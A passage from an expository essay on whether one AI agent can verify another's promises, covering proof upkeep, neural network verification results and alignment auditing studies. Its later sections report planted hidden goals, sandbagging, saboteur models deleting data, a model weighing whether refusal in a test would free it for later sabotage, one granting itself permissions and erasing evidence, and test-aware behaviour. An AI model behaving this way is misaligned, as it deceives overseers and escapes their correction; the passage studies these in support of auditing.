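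Small, mature programs change less often, but they do change. Version 15.0.0 of the seL4 kernel, released on 31 March 2026, was a breaking release, meaning that some programs that use the kernel need to be updated too (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026, *seL4 15.0.0*). Versions 16 and 17, released later that year, also had breaking changes.

### When the agent itself changes

Agents could repair the xv6 proof quickly because it has named parts. When one function changes but still meets its specification, the proofs about its callers can stay the same.

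A neural network has no comparable divisions. Further training can change any weight, and no weight has a specification of what it contributes. Some training methods keep the original weights and add a small set of new ones, but the new weights feed into the same calculation and could still change any output. An old proof about the model therefore has no unchanged part to rely on, unless someone can show that the update was too small to matter.

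A proof about a network can sometimes stay valid after the network is updated. Suppose it has been proved that, for every input in some set, the network scores "delete" at least 0.3 higher than "keep". If an update can shift the difference by at most 0.2 on those inputs, the network will still score "delete" higher. The 0.2 limit is hard to prove. A simple method multiplies together the most that each layer could magnify a change. If each of ten layers could double a change, the result is about a thousandfold, so the proven limit may be far too high to be useful even if the real shift is tiny.

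Researchers have also reused parts of proofs about small networks. In 2023 Ugare, Banerjee, Misailovic and Singh published IVAN, a tool for verifying a network again after a small change, such as rounding its weights to make it faster. Verifiers often split a problem into cases until they can prove each one. IVAN starts from the splits that helped last time, but it still has to prove every case again. On average it was 2.4 times as fast as starting over for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for a set of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each of the aircraft networks has only about 13,000 weights, and the largest language models have roughly a hundred million times as many. A faster second proof also helps A only if someone can produce the first one.

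B can change even if its weights don't. Its owner can rewrite its instructions or connect a new tool, and B may add to its own notes during a job. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents made unstated assumptions as they worked, and that reviewing all of them was infeasible. An agent that had made a bad assumption was hard to correct, so the researchers regularly started new agents with only a written summary of the project. If B reads A's customer list after six hours of other work, it may therefore behave differently than it did when it made the promise.

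A proof can avoid this kind of upkeep by covering every possible change in advance. The proof that programs can't corrupt the xv6 kernel holds for any program, so installing a new one doesn't affect it. The theorem about the Airlock, the enforcement program described earlier, likewise holds for any agent, so B's owner could retrain the model or rewrite its instructions without breaking the proof. But the proof might not cover a new tool, because the theorem assumes that the contract describes everything each tool can do.

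### Promises that bind successors

Suppose B promises not to contact A's customers for a year, and three months later B's owner replaces it with a new agent. A proof about B doesn't cover the successor. Even if the successor inherits B's notes, including the promise, it may not treat the promise as binding.

An enforcement program could control the means of contact, such as the email account, and give a new version access only if it comes with a proof that it will keep the promise. If the first version meets the specification and the enforcement program rejects every successor that doesn't, every version with access to the account meets it. This could work for successors made of ordinary code. A successor whose model decides whom to email couldn't supply the proof, so the enforcement program would have to check each message instead.

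Approving its own successors is harder for B. Suppose the successor will take any action that it can prove safe in Peano Arithmetic. Before handing over, B wants to prove that all of these actions will be safe, including ones B hasn't examined. B therefore needs to know that if Peano Arithmetic proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can establish this only for actions that it can already prove safe. B could use a stronger system, such as PA+1, but the successor would then have a weaker system than B and would face the same problem with its own successor. The enforcement program avoids this problem because it checks one finished proof for each new version, though A still has to trust the proof system.

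### Freezing the version that made the promise

B's owner could also keep the old version running until its promises expire, and use newer versions for everything else. This requires no new proofs, but it has several drawbacks:

- A frozen program doesn't get security fixes. The seL4 Foundation recommended that users upgrade to version 17 because it contained security-relevant changes, many of them to parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover.
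- If the model runs on a provider's server, the provider may change or withdraw it.
- Freezing the weights and the harness isn't enough if B's notes, instructions or tools can still change.
- The frozen version binds only itself, so the promise also has to cover the owner's newer agents.

These drawbacks are smaller when the frozen part is small and the promise is short. For the file job, A and B could freeze the enforcement program and the sandbox for the hour that B has the list. If an urgent security fix came out during that hour, the program could stop the job, erase the sandbox and let A decide whether to start again on the new version. A year-long promise can't avoid updates this way, so A and B would have to agree at the start on who may change the enforcement program and what proof each new version needs.

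## Whether properties of large neural networks can be proved

If B's owner freezes the model during a job, A can at least reason about a fixed mathematical function. Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro, who disagree about much else, both doubt that anyone can prove useful properties of a function as large as a language model. But researchers have been proving properties of smaller networks since the 2010s, and a yearly competition measures their progress.

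### Stating a property of a network

A network turns one list of numbers into another. The properties that researchers prove nearly all have the same form: for every input in this region, the output stays in that region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it as

> ∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x))

Here f is the network, X is the region of allowed inputs, and ψ is a condition on the output.

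The most widely studied property is local robustness. Suppose a network labels a photo as a stop sign. A proof of local robustness shows that "stop sign" still gets the highest score for every image whose color values each differ from the photo's by at most a small amount ε. The proof doesn't cover a second photo of the same sign taken from further away.

Other properties cover whole situations. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that take five numbers as input and advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* gives the example of requiring that a network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby at the same height. Engineers can state this exactly because "nearby" is a range of distances.

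### How verifiers work

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. It can't try every input, so it calculates limits on what the output could be. If even the worst value within those limits satisfies the condition, no counterexample exists.

The simplest networks consist of units that each add up their weighted inputs and then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input x between -1 and 1, in which two units both compute ReLU(x) and the output subtracts one from the other:

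> y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is always 0. Verifiers have three main ways to find this out, and the cheaper two don't get there:

1. Interval bounds track only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between -1 and 1. The method has lost the information that both units depend on the same x.
2. Linear relaxation keeps the connection to x by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least λx, for any slope λ from 0 to 1. So y is at most (x + 1)/2 − λx. If λ is 1/2, the x cancels and y is at most 1/2. By the same argument y is at least -1/2. No other slope gives a tighter result.
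3. Splitting considers the active and inactive cases separately. If x is positive, both units equal x exactly, and y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both units are 0, and so is y.

Splitting needs the linear expressions to work here. Interval bounds alone would still put y between -1 and 1 in the positive case.

The number of cases created by splitting can grow very quickly. Suppose a network has n such pairs, each with its own input, and adds up their results. After the verifier has split k of the inputs, each remaining pair could still contribute up to 1/2, so the upper limit on the total is (n − k)/2. To prove that the total never reaches 0.1, the verifier has to split all n inputs, which makes 2^n cases, or 1,024 for 10 pairs and about 10^15 for 50.

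A person would notice that every pair cancels and check the pairs one at a time. In a trained network this is rarely possible, because later layers mix the units together. When verification is feasible, it is usually because many units stay active, or stay inactive, throughout the region and need no splitting. A larger region leaves more units undecided.

Loose bounds also get worse with depth, because each layer starts from the previous layer's errors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they divided networks between two graphics processors and had to use interval bounds for some intermediate steps. The final bounds shifted by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by up to about 790 in a six-layer one. They were still valid, but bounds that loose would prove very little.

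### What NP-completeness does and doesn't imply

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" (2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "a or b or not c". A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

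NP-completeness describes the worst case. It doesn't show that B's network is one of the hard ones, and it doesn't rule out a fast method for some useful class of networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 networks in a set built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

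When B supplies a proof for A to check, the proof's length can be a problem. A counterexample is always short because it is a single input, but a proof that no counterexample exists may have to go through exponentially many cases. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true properties of networks have no short proof, so B couldn't supply one however much computing power it had.

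Delegation Risk Framework also makes a more sweeping argument based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behavior. This matters less to A than it may seem, because A is asking about one program, and a model that accepts texts up to a fixed length has finitely many possible inputs, though far too many to try.

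### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verifiers took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting and has won every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple entry that calculates bounds but never splits settled 1,551.

These are some of the networks involved:

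| Networks | Weights | What the verifier had to decide | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Whether the label is the same throughout a region around some paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Whether the advice is acceptable over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Whether tiny changes to an image can alter its label | 123 of 200 |
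| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Whether changes to between one pixel and the whole image can alter its label | 18 of 18 |

Neural network verifiers have improved. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu properties, some attempts took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties, with a time limit of under two minutes for each property.

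The largest network in the competition has hardly changed, though. In 2025 it was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times as large.

Even that comparison overstates what the verifiers can do. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many weights as VGG16, and the winning verifier still failed on 77 of their 200 problems. The transformers' designers had made them unusually shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, to make verification easier. The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty, which also depends on the type of network and how much of the input can vary. Several networks with more than 60 million weights were manageable partly because they had only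 two or five inputs.

One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, and no other tool came close. ACT may have found a better method, but the organizers penalized it for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems. The vision transformer problems are also a poor test for such mistakes, because their designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples.

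Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organizers rejected. The winner gave one such answer, and a tool with a late bug gave 955. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equivalent way to check a claim that no counterexample exists. They hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check. Until then, A would have to trust a large, complicated verifier instead of a small proof checker.

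### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A network performs millions or billions of additions, and different hardware may perform them in a different order.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs, and the organizers run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on details of that software.

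For a language model, a small rounding difference can change which word fragment scores highest, and every later fragment may then differ too. A would need a proof that allows for rounding on whatever hardware B's provider uses. The verifier PyRAT does this for ordinary processors, but not for graphics processors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies software verification tools more directly, to the code that runs the network. It collects 912 test programs, from single units to complete networks.

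### Language models

Language models are transformers, which use a component called attention to set how much each word fragment draws on each of the others, in shares that add up to 1. A verifier that ignores this total loses a lot of information. Suppose there are three shares, the first between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two shares to tie at 0.5. But the third share is at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.8 for the other two. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, so the first is always larger.

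This example comes from *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), which applied such methods to two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 124 million and 355 million weights. On the larger version, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be true. Each input took about 45 minutes. Other work on tighter bounds for attention includes *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

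These are impressive sizes for a transformer, but the results have two limitations. For the deeper layers, the researchers estimated part of the approximation error from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate is strong evidence, not proof. The regions were also extremely small. A language model represents each word fragment as a list of numbers, and the researchers let these numbers vary by only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other fragment, so each region contained exactly one real text. Such a certificate shows that the model is stable, but A can't learn from it what the model would do if a single word in its instructions changed.

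### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A verifier that knew why a network works might need to check far fewer cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on very small transformers, with a single attention-only layer, trained to pick the largest of K numbers.

To see how an explanation helps, suppose K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Trying every input means running the model 64^4 times, or about 17 million. Now suppose an analyst finds that the model pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it. The proof could use this as follows:

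1. For each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, calculate how much more attention the larger one gets.
2. Use the smallest of these differences to work out the least attention that the largest number can ever receive.
3. For each number, check that this much attention raises its own score by more than the other inputs could raise any rival's.
4. Count every input that fails the check as a mistake. The remaining share is a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

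With 20 numbers there would be about 10^36 inputs but still only 2,016 pairs. If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid but gives a low and perhaps useless minimum. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading explanations, since a good one should lead to a proof that is both short and tight. It cites further uses by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

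Gross and colleagues found that understanding a model better allowed shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But even in a one-layer model, they couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. They also identified an obstacle, compounding structureless errors, that is likely to be worse in larger models. An explanation such as "this part copies the number" is only approximately true, and the remainder looks like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst case of that noise. If 100 parts each add an error of 0.01 in a random direction, the total is typically about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for 1.

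They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about the typical case. This would be risky for A, because B's owner or the author of a malicious document can search for inputs on which the errors do add up. A guarantee of average accuracy has the same weakness, since a model that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs could still fail on every input an attacker chooses.

Zhang and colleagues use proof in a more limited way, to test explanations of parts of a model. Earlier researchers had identified two attention components in the smaller GPT-2 that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. For one component, they could prove in all 60 cases that its main focus stayed the same under very small changes to the input. For the other, they could prove this in only one case. These results concern the model's first layer and don't depend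 on sampling. They make a claim about a component more precise, but A would need claims about the whole model.

### What the proof would have to say

Even if a future verifier could handle a trillion weights as easily as today's verifiers handle 13,000, A would still have to specify what to prove. Nobody has a formal statement of "keeps its promise" that covers every text B's model might read.

The first difficulty is defining the region of inputs. The images that look almost the same as a given photo can be described roughly by a range for each color value, but no such range describes the messages that mean almost the same thing as a given message. The competition included an attempt at a substitute, for classifiers that recognize, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers used software to generate variations of each sentence, from changed letters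 to complete paraphrases. They then used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained those lists. The verifier had to decide whether the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box.

The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a box may contain points that don't correspond to any sentence, and may leave out a paraphrase that the software didn't generate. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, which is much larger than the 4,000-weight classifier.

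Specifying the allowed changes would be more exact. If 20 words in a message each have five acceptable versions, there are 5^20 possible messages, or about 95 trillion, and a verifier might be able to bound the network's outputs for all of them at once. This would cover rewordings of one message, but not a new message from a competitor offering to buy the list.

The condition on the output is just as hard to write. Logics for describing sequences of events can express some conditions exactly, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies such a logic to language model output. A might write in it, "with probability at least 0.98, the output never contains a customer's name". But B's model could still describe the customers without naming them, or encode the names. An agent also calls its model many times during a job, and each output affects later inputs,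 so the promise concerns the whole sequence of calls.

If A can write an exact condition on each output, an enforcement program can often check the outputs, and then A doesn't need a proof about the model. A proof about the weights would be most useful for promises that no program can check one output at a time. Secrecy is an example, because checking it means comparing what B would send after reading two different lists.

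Comparisons like this can now be written in the competition's standard format for properties. A new version released in 2026 can describe several runs of the same network, which the old one couldn't. Two sets of problems about the ACAS Xu networks exist only in the new format, and the winner settled all 100 of them. So A could now state a secrecy condition about a network in a standard language, at least if the lists and messages were short, fixed rows of numbers. It would still have to define which outputs count as messages to outsiders.

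### What AI-written proofs could change

AI agents have made it much easier to prove properties of ordinary code, and they can also help build verifiers for neural networks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months, and it finished second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organizers rejected none of its answers. An AI agent can therefore build a verifier about as good as the best one available. But Vibecheck uses mostly known methods and has the same limits as other verifiers. It settled 111 of the 200 vision transformer problems, 12 fewer than the winner.

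Proof assistants aren't ready for large networks either. Daggitt (2026) describes an obvious plan of writing the network down in a system such as Lean or Rocq, stating the property there, and sending it to a specialized verifier. But just writing down the network may crash the proof assistant. With one weight per line, it would take about 59,000 times as many lines as the Riemann proof just to write down a trillion-weight model. This is partly an engineering problem, and AI agents are good at solving those.

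The number of cases is a deeper problem. Agents could work on the xv6 proof one function at a time, but they would first have to find a comparable structure in B's weights. AI systems may become much better than people at finding such structure, and automated explanations could then lead to compact proofs about larger models. But if part of what the weights do is noise, a better explanation won't remove it, and the proof will still have to allow for the worst case.

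Another approach is to study the type of network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates kinds of transformer to simpler machines that mathematicians already understand well. Such results can show what a given design can or cannot compute. They would help A if B's design made a breach impossible, but any model that can write arbitrary text can write out a customer list.

### Networks built for verification

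B's developer could also make the proof easier by training the network for it. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the score that training optimizes, so the network learns weights that give tight bounds. The 2026 competition used six image classifiers from a recent certified training project, and the table shows three of them. The allowed change is the most that each color value may move on a scale from 0 to 255. "Provably correct" means that the network labels a test image correctly and the verifier proves that no allowed change can alter the label.

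| Images | Allowed change | Correct | Provably correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41% | 28% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right, so these networks give up a lot of accuracy for guarantees about changes that people would barely notice. A wider network did slightly better on the first task, getting 85% correct, but the share that the verifier could prove fell to 60%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images, compared with 7% for the narrower network. If this pattern continues, developers will have to choose between more capable models and more provable ones, and a provable language model won't help A if few people want to use it.

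In principle the sacrifice may not be necessary. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theorem that, roughly, any network has a close imitation that even simple interval bounds can verify. But the known way to construct the imitation probably makes it exponentially large. How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its outputs. One set of competition problems comes from a program that rewrites networks to give the same outputs with more undecided units, which makes them harder to verify. B's owner could use such a program to make inspection fail. Nobody has a general program that makes large models easier to verify while keeping their outputs the same.

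Tools can verify some specialized networks that do small jobs. Two-level lattice networks have a fixed structure that allows fast verification, and five tools settled all 32 problems about them. The largest of these networks had 67 million weights, but each had only two inputs. The competition also includes networks that certify whether a control system will stay safe. The property must hold for every state in a bounded range, not just near some examples. Several tools settled all 12 of those problems, on networks with a few thousand weights and at most six inputs.

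Training for verification requires the developer to specify the property first, so it doesn't help when that specification is missing. A developer could instead give the network a task that is easy to specify. For example, B's language model could do the reading and writing, while a small network with a few numerical inputs makes the one decision that A cares about. A would then need a proof only about the small network, as long as A trusted the source of its inputs.

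One proposal along these lines is to use verified sentence classifiers to screen what goes into larger systems. But the classifier works on numbers that a language model produces from each sentence. If that model represented a request for the customer list as a harmless question, the classifier could meet its specification and still let the request through.

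## Whether inspecting and testing a model can stand in for proof

A can inspect B's model even if nobody can prove what it will do. For the file job, an inspection without false alarms only has to catch half of all cheats, but it has to catch 98% if selling the list is worth 101 to B. Researchers measure how well inspections work through auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden goal or habit and give it to investigators who don't know what it is.

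### Finding a planted goal

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers built for a game in which teams try to discover a model's hidden goal. The researchers trained it on documents about an invented study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden goal.

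Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used this task while developing the agent.

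Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of hidden behaviors. They planted 14 in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations. They combined two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

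With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another AI write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped less, and some tools lowered the success rate. One of these altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

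How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, which B's owner could choose, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

One of the behaviors resembles cheating only one client. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this through chat. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the users it generated worked at Anthropic.

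### False alarms

All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would have wrongly flagged a model without one. Two other audits did include models with no hidden behavior.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were concealing their abilities, and another team had to work out which ones were. The investigators had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their internal activity. They caught one of the two and wrongly flagged all three honest models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two of the five correctly.

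Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a much better result on an easier problem. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who audits models professionally had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two models.

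| Hidden trait | Investigator | Found | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a reward model | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| The same | AI agent | 13% of runs, 42% when pooled | None included |
| 14 behaviors in 56 models | AI agent | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | None included |
| Concealed abilities | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sabotage without concealment | Human with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

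### Reading a model's internal activity

While a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that describes activations in words, using two models that start as copies of the one under inspection. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

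Anthropic has used this tool in audits before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a more worrying case, in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The tool described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. A would want this kind of information about an agent that was supposed to delete a file.

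The descriptions also contain many false claims. For example, the tool's description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighboring points in the text are more reliable than claims that appear only once. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims, but this didn't make the tool better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer.

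A needs judgments of this kind because it wants to know how B would behave if something changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested such judgments on thousands of ordinary behaviors that nobody had planted. An AI system read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Three tools for reading activations, including the one above, did not improve the AI system's predictions.

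The tools usually identified both the feature that mattered and the behavior, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behavior, the descriptions stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. The tools might therefore show that B's model registers a competitor's offer without showing whether the offer would change what B does.

Planted goals are easier to detect because they often look out of place. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which each of two models had three planted goals, such as promoting an invented dessert. Some internal features were on average 5 to 22 times as active when the goal appeared as when it didn't, and suppressing them removed the behavior. But the researchers already had prompts that triggered each goal, and A wouldn't know what to ask.

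### Tests before release

Test results also affect what developers release. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorized, and the other measured whether it reported its actions accurately. Agent A relies on both behaviors when agent B promises to use a file for only one job and to confirm that it has deleted the file.

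This is good evidence that tests can detect a difference between two models, and that a developer will sometimes act on it at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about models that pass the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* cites alignment evaluations to argue that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, objects that tests of everyday tasks can't support such a general conclusion, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic.

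OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the news site Transformer, the company wrote that if the model tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it". An OpenAI researcher said he was very worried that the model was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. That is an expert's suspicion, and the newer GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't always hide its faults, since it failed two evaluations.

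### When a model suspects a test

Many models can detect that they are probably in a test. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the saboteurs received an unauthorized order to release an AI model. It considered in its written reasoning whether the order was a test, noted that refusing might earn it more freedom for real sabotage later, and then refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but another model might not write it down.

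Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They used a tool to describe 50 sampled points in each response, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 real programming conversations, both about designing tests.

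Researchers disagree about how much models' ability to recognize tests undermines the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed. In experiments from 2025, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested, so some of the apparent benefit of safety training may come from recognizing tests. In another experiment, training a model on documents about how evaluations work made it score as safer without ever mentioning that it was being tested, so removing responses that mention a test would not correct for this effect.

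Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models are more likely to comply with a request if they take it for a test of their abilities, so a total count of responses in which a model suspects a test can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models detect tests and that this measurably affects safety, but that six ways of measuring awareness barely agreed with each other. Testers can also make their scenarios more convincing. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11.

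A bad test result is usually more informative than a good one. If B sells a dummy list during a test, A has a strong reason not to hire it. If B deletes the list, it may have done so because it recognized the test. With the simulation strategy described earlier, A could tolerate a recognition rate of up to about 44% when the payoff from cheating was 5, but no more than 2% when it was 101. Nobody can yet compare a real model with these limits, because the available measures show whether a model's suspicion rises or falls, not how likely it thinks it is that it's being tested.

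### Hidden behavior that no test detects

Theoretical computer scientists have proved that, in some neural networks, someone can plant behavior that no test can detect in a realistic amount of computing time. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

The result shows that such networks can exist, which rules out a universal test that would protect A from any developer, however malicious. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces them, and a developer who isn't trying to hide anything has no reason to build one. Investigators also found many of the goals that researchers had planted by ordinary training.

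It therefore matters who trained B's model. A hidden rule about customer lists is unlikely if B uses a popular model from a company with no interest in A's customers, but A can't rule one out if B's owner trained the model. Tools that describe activations in words may be particularly weak at finding such a rule, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put an implanted trigger into words even when other techniques can detect it.

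### AI systems as inspectors

So far, AI inspectors have done worse than people when both had the same task. Three of four human teams solved the game that an AI agent solved in 13% of runs. In the sabotage audit, the AI agent's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always recognized the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it left these findings out when it summarized thousands of conversations, many of which contained minor misbehavior. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious conversations.

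These comparisons involved few people, and newer AI models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the gap may have narrowed. AI inspectors can also do more testing than a person, who could not hold 2,100 conversations with B before a small deal.

Newer inspectors have a different weakness, which is that two of them can get different results when testing the same agents. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 tested whether two other agents, based on Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, would cheat on impossible programming tasks. A panel of AI judges rated the cheating from 1 to 10. The two agents averaged 4.8 and 3.9 when Grok ran the tests, but both scored near 1 when GPT-5.6 Sol ran them.

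Small changes to the setup had equally large effects. Giving the inspector a real codebase as inspiration cut Grok's two results to 1.3 and 1.8. Giving it records of how the agent had behaved on a related benchmark raised one score from 1.7 to 6.1, and a short description of the benchmark alone had most of that effect. A could get a clean result for B just by choosing the wrong inspector or instructions, so using several of each would be safer.

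Given the same evidence about B, A may understand B no better by using B's model than by using a different one. Karvonen and colleagues tested a similar case with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained both on the same records of past experiments to predict how edits to a prompt would change Qwen's behavior, then did the same for Llama's behavior. In each case, the other model predicted as well as the model predicting itself. Earlier studies had mixed results.

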